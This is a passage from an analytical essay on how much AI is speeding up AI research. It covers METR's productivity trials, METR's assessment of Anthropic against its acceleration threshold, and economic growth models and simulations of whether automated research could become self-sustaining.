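But AI surely helps with more than code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa ultimately estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents in spring 2026, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

### Why people misjudge their own uplift

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but unreliable. The best evidence of this comes from a trial in which METR randomly decided which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had slowed them down by 20%.

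The slowdown is now only of historical interest, because the developers used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The 40-percentage-point gap between what the developers believed and what the experiment measured still matters. METR knows of no other study that compares survey and experimental results for the same quantity in the same people.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but it did not produce a reliable estimate of the speed-up. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helped these developers most, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Randomised trials have become harder to run as AI has become more useful.

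People may also report how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more value they produce. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true, because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week of work, but if the dashboard was never worth a week, the project has gained much less than that.

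Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of its measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

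Anthropic has used surveys of its staff as evidence in its safety reports. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. In a review published that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. METR said the staff survey gave little evidence because its sample was small, its answer options were coarse and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

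In a later poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate of the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. Redwood Research considered a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. In its April report on the model, Anthropic described AI's contribution as "well short of" a doubling of the overall pace of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest public evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic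 also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to unreleased models.

METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied the tokens METR used for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations.

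Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

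The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. During that earlier period, Epoch AI's own index was already rising about twice as fast as before 2024. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

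The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the method of analysis is right. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, though Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Alternatively, METR suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors distorts the comparison. Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right, and the public evidence does not settle it.

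METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

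The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. If AI is improving more slowly at open-ended work, the acceleration in the abilities it still needs for research may be smaller than 1.9.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions:

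1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July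 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed four days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its planned share sale. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then reported in an amendment filed on November 10 that it had done so. On November 9, it had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 concluding, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

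The two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Its policy allows this because the first condition covers expected as well as observed progress. Investors should therefore not treat the announcement as a measurement showing that AI has already doubled the pace.

METR's estimates are close to the threshold of two but don't clearly pass it. The estimated pace is 1.9, or about 1.7 if only AI's share of the increase is counted. Cotra's reading is still reasonable, because the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Testing a stricter rule, under which AI alone must double the pace, would require better evidence than METR was able to publish.

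### What the acceleration implies for uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument concerns effective compute, whose growth rate on a logarithmic scale is that of training compute, c, plus that of algorithmic progress, a. Doubling c + a gives 2c + 2a. If training compute still contributes only c, better methods must contribute the remaining c + 2a. So algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

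(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress, with compute growth unchanged. This range assumes that algorithmic efficiency now grows one to two times as fast as compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the required speedup is 2.7 times if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and 3.5 times if it grows threefold.

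The next step is to convert the speed-up in algorithmic progress into an uplift in labour. The two differ because research needs experiments as well as researchers' time. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra experiment compute, AI would then have to multiply labour by nine to make research three times as fast.

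The table applies both steps to several estimates of acceleration, with c/a between 0.5 and 1. For an acceleration of x, the first step gives x + (x − 1) × c/a. Except in the third row, the table assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Source of the figure | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative estimates | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
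| 1.4 | METR, with all developers' models | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | METR's main estimate, counting only AI's share | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2.8 | Top of METR's 95% interval | 3.7 to 4.6 | 14 to 21 |

Cotra allows for a wider range, from fourfold to ninefold, and then raises the figure to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement then takes more work, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. A tenfold uplift would in effect give each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Cotra stresses that this is worth far more than ten times the staff, because people in a large team have to coordinate and get in one another's way.

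The equal weighting of labour and experiments is the weakest part of the argument. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour a weight of 0.55, which would lower the uplift needed for a doubling to between 5.3 and 7.4. A weight of only 0.3 would raise it to between 21 and 39, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. Anyone who thinks experiment compute is the main bottleneck therefore has reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that faster researchers are the cause.

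Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to ten. The match is weak support, given the record of such reports. The code figures offer a better check, and the calculation can also be run in reverse, from uplift to progress. Kwa's uplift of 2.5 in the spring would speed up algorithmic progress about 1.6 times and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times. These results agree well with METR's estimate from all developers' models, and with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling.

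The uplift would have had to double or triple between spring and autumn to account for a pace of 1.9. It may have done so, since the uplift that staff reported tripled, from fourfold in March to twelvefold. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, their answers still show how much the uplift grew, even though they overstate its size. But the surveys may have asked different questions.

METR's figure of 1.9 also covers the whole year from October 2025, and the agents were less useful for much of that year. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors merged only 2.5 times as much code as in the baseline years. Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6 for that quarter, which would speed up overall progress by only 13% to 17%. This fits METR's view that other causes contributed to the early part of the acceleration. Extra code cannot explain a near-doubling over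 the full year. Either agents helped substantially with other kinds of research, or causes besides AI did more than METR thinks, or 1.9 is too high.

Some disagreements about "doubling" arise only because the term is applied to different things. Kwa calculates that doubling the speed of research itself takes an uplift of about 3.5, roughly half of what the table shows. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall improvement in capabilities, part of which comes from training compute.

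### Whether agents have only taken the easy improvements

A year of faster progress might also be a one-off gain, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, where some improvements are out of the agents' reach. Suppose a company's researchers alone would find 10% of the remaining improvements each year. The company then adds agents that can reach 40% of all improvements and find half of the remaining ones within their reach each year. In the first year, the company finds 2.8 times as many improvements as it would have without agents. In the second year it finds 1.7 times as many, and in the third only about 1.2 times. By the fourth year it finds fewer than it would have without agents, because the agents have already found most of the ones within their reach.

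A measurement in the first year would show a large acceleration, even though the agents could never have replaced the researchers. But Anthropic introduced several better models during the year METR studied, so the pace could have stayed high even if each model soon ran out of improvements it could find.

One way to tell the difference is to look at the discoveries themselves. AI played only a small part in the nanoGPT speedrun up to April 2026, so the speedrun gives little sign that agents are speeding up discovery. However, volunteers in a public contest have far less computing power than Anthropic, and those results predate the models behind the latest acceleration. No AI company has published a list of its discoveries that shows which improvements went into each model and how much of the work agents did. Such a list would be much better evidence than the amount of code.

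## Working out whether automated research would speed itself up

The pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled while people still lead most of the research. If AI took over the rest, the pace could keep rising, settle at a new level or fall back. Automated researchers would improve AI software, and better software would give the company more or better automated researchers. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas for the next researcher. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from economics to compare these two effects in AI research after full automation.

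The automated workforce would be far larger than the human one from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion tokens would amount to the daily work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the figure between 2 million and 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute than today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its inference compute to serve customers.

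### The growth equation

Let A stand for software quality and E for research labour. (In the earlier equation for algorithmic progress, E stood for experiment compute.) Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

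growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, software that is twice as good improves half as fast in percentage terms. A company with human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to keep the percentage rate steady.

After full automation, better software itself enlarges the workforce. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many. If the improvement lies in training instead, the company gets more capable researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number still rises in proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E is a constant multiple of A, and the growth rate becomes

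growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort are the ratio r = λ/β. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They start from an estimate that better methods alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings the pace has risen more than tenfold, and the time elapsed is

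4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

With λ = 0.80, each doubling instead takes 16% longer than the last, and nine doublings take six and a half years. By then the growth rate is about a quarter of what it was at the start. The table shows the same calculation for several values of λ, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

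| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 16% longer | Never |
| 1.01 | 1.0 | The same | Never |
| 1.21 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.92 | 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months |

A longer first doubling lengthens the whole schedule. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the most commonly used figure, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the pace reaches tenfold after 29 months instead of 17. The equation also fails when extended too far. In Chan and colleagues' example, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the pace reaches tenfold. They accept that this is impossible and that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

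Even if r is below 1, the arrival of automated researchers could cause a burst of rapid progress. Suppose automation multiplies the effective workforce by ten and λ is 0.80. Progress then starts 6.3 times as fast as before (10^0.8) and slows with each doubling. The first ten months bring as much progress as three years at the old pace, and the pace returns to its old level after about two years. A large enough jump in the workforce could therefore compress years of progress into months without the self-sustaining acceleration that Chan and colleagues treat as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

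### Estimates of r

Forecasters can infer r from the past. When the workforce grows steadily, software quality settles at the pace where E^λ and A^β rise equally fast, which gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

For example, if the number of researchers grew 2.2-fold and software quality tripled each year, r would be about 1.4 (ln 3 / ln 2.2).

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The corresponding 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes fading progress. The values in the 17-month example average the central estimates for the three fields.

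These estimates may be too high because researchers made their discoveries while computing power was growing rapidly. Some apparent software gains may have been possible only with more chips, as with the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms bring no further gain until a company has the training compute to exploit them. Automated research on a fixed stock of chips would then stall. They also suggest a counterargument, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because companies kept scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

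There are also reasons to think r is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training and better tools for the finished model. They also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. If that is false, gains in capability are worth more than the equation implies. The count of researchers could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published in a field, but ideas also come from neighbouring fields, whose workforce may have grown at a different rate.

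The average λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, even though people in a larger workforce duplicate more of one another's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly fade. However, steady past growth reveals only r, the ratio of λ to β. If r is 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72, and the pace still rises tenfold, after 23 months instead of 17. The high λ is therefore more a sign of unreliable data than proof that r is below 1.

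### Whether labour can replace experiments

The growth equation has no place for experiment compute, and many sceptics consider this its main fault. Whitfill and Wu replace E with research effort, which combines labour L and research compute K:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on compute, and ρ depends on how easily labour and compute replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with enough thought, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research effort, however many researchers the company has.

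The condition for explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1, as before |
| σ equal to 1 | r is above 1/(1 − γ), or 2 if labour and compute have equal weight |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas become easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI. In the middle case, where the weights are equal, none of the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill would be enough if they describe research effort as a whole, because all of them are below 2.

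Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips at various times from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 means that labour can readily replace compute.

Their other specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models have grown so fast that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. Even so, the companies kept spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without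 extra experiments.

Neither estimate is good enough to base a forecast on. Both rely on the same 27 observations from four companies. If the first specification were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the analysis should not have changed its result, but the result changed completely. The other specification depends on the crude assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's Josh You has since estimated that experiments used far more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs did. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were constant. But if the ratio changed over time, so did the number of experiments, and Whitfill and Wu concede that their estimate could then be badly wrong.

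Other evidence gives some support to the pessimistic specification. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports research in which the improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers might learn to do it better. If a test at a thousandth of the full size were enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so the extrapolation would have to keep improving.

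Even if chips do set a limit, it may be a high one. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. This limit comes from letting L go to infinity in the formula for research effort, which leaves 0.5^(1/ρ), or 32, if labour and compute have equal weights. The limit falls to twofold at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0 extra researchers would bring no speed-up.

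The ratio of compute to staff has changed by orders of magnitude over AI's history without either becoming a hard limit on research. This is evidence against a low σ for raw compute. It is weaker evidence about large experiments, because the number each company can run may have changed much less.

An experiment inside a company could settle more than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate most needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments. Using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

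### Hard tasks, parallel work, long training runs and data

Some parts of AI research may resist automation. Suppose that the compute a model needs has two parts, and that AI can reduce only one of them. If the two start out equal, eliminating the part it can reduce only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the other part makes up most of the compute. A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can become at most twice as fast.

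This objection is weaker if AI keeps taking over more of the tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which growth takes off despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. There are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow the rest. Lorica reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some indirect evidence, but people would probably still be doing part of the work at the end of that year, so the finding does not show what would happen after full automation.

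The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. Researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and extra researchers cannot help with a step that depends on a result nobody has yet. In the growth equation, a λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, but a larger workforce still makes faster progress, without limit. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), warn that the equation may not hold for extremely large workforces. Economists have checked it against industries that grow by a few percent a year.

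A METR study from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, shows agents reaching such a limit early. On the nanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, so more copies of the same agent would have added little. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed.

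Better agents might still add a lot, and full automation would improve the agents as well as increase their number. A fast agent can also finish a sequence of steps sooner. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel's claim that AI already works at about ten times human speed. That would speed up thinking and writing code, but it would not make an experiment on the same chips finish any sooner.

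Long training runs also cause delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. Progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, software is 1,024 times better after a year. This growth is much faster than exponential but remains finite on every date. Ord considers this kind of growth important and neglected. He finds that growth to infinity by a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

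In the 17-month example, each doubling from the third onward takes less than three months, less time than many frontier training runs take. If every doubling needed its own three-month run, the pace would level off at 1.5 times its starting value and never reach tenfold. But a single run could include several doublings' worth of improvements, so training time limits the number of runs more than the total gain.

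Companies might also shorten the rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so runs could become progressively faster. Chan and colleagues add that a company can keep improving a finished model without repeating the first stage of training. Both replies are reasonable, but a company that uses an efficiency gain entirely to train the same model sooner gives up the better model it could have trained in the same time.

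Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that surpasses them. Reasoning training can avoid both problems in much of AI research, where software gives quick feedback, but in biology feedback often has to come from slow and costly laboratory work.

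Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow abilities need to feed back into research, so a shortage of data outside AI research would not necessarily stop AI research from speeding itself up. AI could become much faster at improving its own training while making ordinary progress in fields that require data from the physical world.

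### A test of present conditions

The condition r > 1 applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues have devised a test for the present, when people and AI share the work. It asks whether progress would keep speeding up if a company's human staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. The answer is yes if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(A) > 1

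The return to research plays the same role as r, but its inputs include experiment compute and AI use as well as human labour. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They take the last quantity from Epoch AI's data on training compute and capability, in which multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The rise in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

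Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the new model made Anthropic's research as a whole 15% more productive, the condition would hold. At the threshold, research effort rises in exact proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as E does with A in the equation for full automation.

No study has measured this quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the later poll, Anthropic's staff put the uplift at fourfold. Spread over 16 points, this comes to ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

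The 9% is probably too high, for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. That figure also measures how much faster people work, and labour is only part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

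Staff surveys at Anthropic allow a crude check on the trend. The reported uplift rose from fourfold in March 2026 to about twelvefold in the autumn. If scores rose over those months at the recent rate of 14 points a year, they gained eight or nine points, and the uplift grew by about 13% per point. That growth rate is close to the threshold, but it comes from the same unreliable kind of survey. If labour accounts for half of research effort, the rate falls to 6–7% per point.

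The threshold is also uncertain. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research would lower it to between 8% and 13%. It would fall to 7% if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs only triple, and rise to 42% if efficiency grows 1.5-fold. The 9% can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on which published figure a forecaster chooses. The test is better for tracking a company's progress towards self-sustaining acceleration than for declaring that the company has reached it.

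METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled doesn't show that the condition already holds, because a weaker loop can also double the pace while outside inputs keep growing. At 9% per point, an extra 1% of effective compute raises research effort by about 0.6% (6.5 × 9%). If the return to research is 1, this eventually adds 0.6% to algorithmic efficiency, which in turn adds about another 0.3%, and so on. These shrinking additions bring the total to 1/(1 − 0.585), or 2.4 times the original gain.

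A loop of this strength would therefore eventually make progress 2.4 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would. A strength of only 7.7% a point would be enough for a lasting doubling. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would fade with a weak loop but keep speeding up with a self-sustaining one. The effects of a weak loop take time to build up, so if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed within a year, its loop may already be stronger than 7.7% a point.

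METR's other evidence gives some reason to expect the loop to strengthen. Mowshowitz highlights its finding of no strong diminishing returns so far, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR is more cautious because it found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous.

Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, which help to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. They leave the economic loop out of their calculation because it is slower, and the expected slowdown in compute supply would weaken it further.

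### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) gives a more pessimistic reading of the model from Cunningham and colleagues. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Less generous inputs can produce a gap of this size. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, spread over 16 ECI points, comes to about 6% a point. If labour accounts for half of research effort, that falls to 3%, about a fifth of the 15% threshold. Naam's lower figure is therefore quite plausible as an average since early 2025. It is a poor guide to how far away the threshold is now, because each new model has been contributing more.

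Smith also summarizes the argument that OpenAI's agents can still automate only short pieces of research. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But under either view, automation would begin with short tasks. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help doubled between March and October, so this argument may not hold for long.

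Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is the most direct evidence against this view, although its lowest alternative estimate is almost no acceleration and, as Smith notes, it relies on unpublished data. Naam's argument is now considerably weaker, but an investor who distrusts company data could still reasonably accept it.

The remaining arguments concern diminishing returns. Naam expects each gain in capability to produce a smaller speed-up, and progress to require exponentially more chips and money. Smith reports a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

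An explosion depends on whether λ is greater than β. If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, but that alone does not rule out an explosion, and the estimates of r already account for diminishing returns. Research has also needed exponentially growing inputs throughout its history, which companies have supplied by hiring people and buying chips. Under full automation, better software would supply the labour but not the chips, so Naam's point about resources is strongest if labour cannot replace experiments.

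Naam also argues that, even before full automation, better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace of progress. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency triples each year only if research inputs also triple. If staff and chips only doubled each year, AI would have to multiply research effort by another 1.5 every year to make up the difference. An uplift from AI that looks large inside a company could then produce no acceleration.

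Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and calls for better data. The most useful data would come from a randomized trial in which researchers do the same kinds of work with an older or a newer model, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. The trial would directly measure how much one more ECI point raises research productivity.

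## Turning assumptions into dates with a simulation

The growth equation describes research after full automation, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate when automation will come. Instead, they simulate the years before it. They write equations for how compute, staff and the share of research done by AI affect one another, and choose a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. A computer draws one value from each distribution, simulates progress in small time steps and records when AI reaches the milestone. The dates recorded over many runs form another distribution. Half the runs reach the milestone by the median date. The most likely year can be earlier than the median, because some runs reach the milestone much later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario of superhuman AI in the year they then considered most likely, though their medians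 were somewhat later.

### A model with eight parameters

The model that Kwa built for METR is small enough to follow by hand. It has two equations:

growth rate of S = constant × (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency (A in the growth equation), C is compute, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the uplift in labour per task is 1/(1 − f). If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each of the others. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

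The second equation is an S-curve. When effective compute (C × S) equals E, AI can do half the tasks. The automation speed v determines how quickly that share rises from there, though the share never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses". In the simulation, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026. AI can do between a quarter and a half of research tasks at that point, which means an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. β is between 0.3 and 1, and labour has 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

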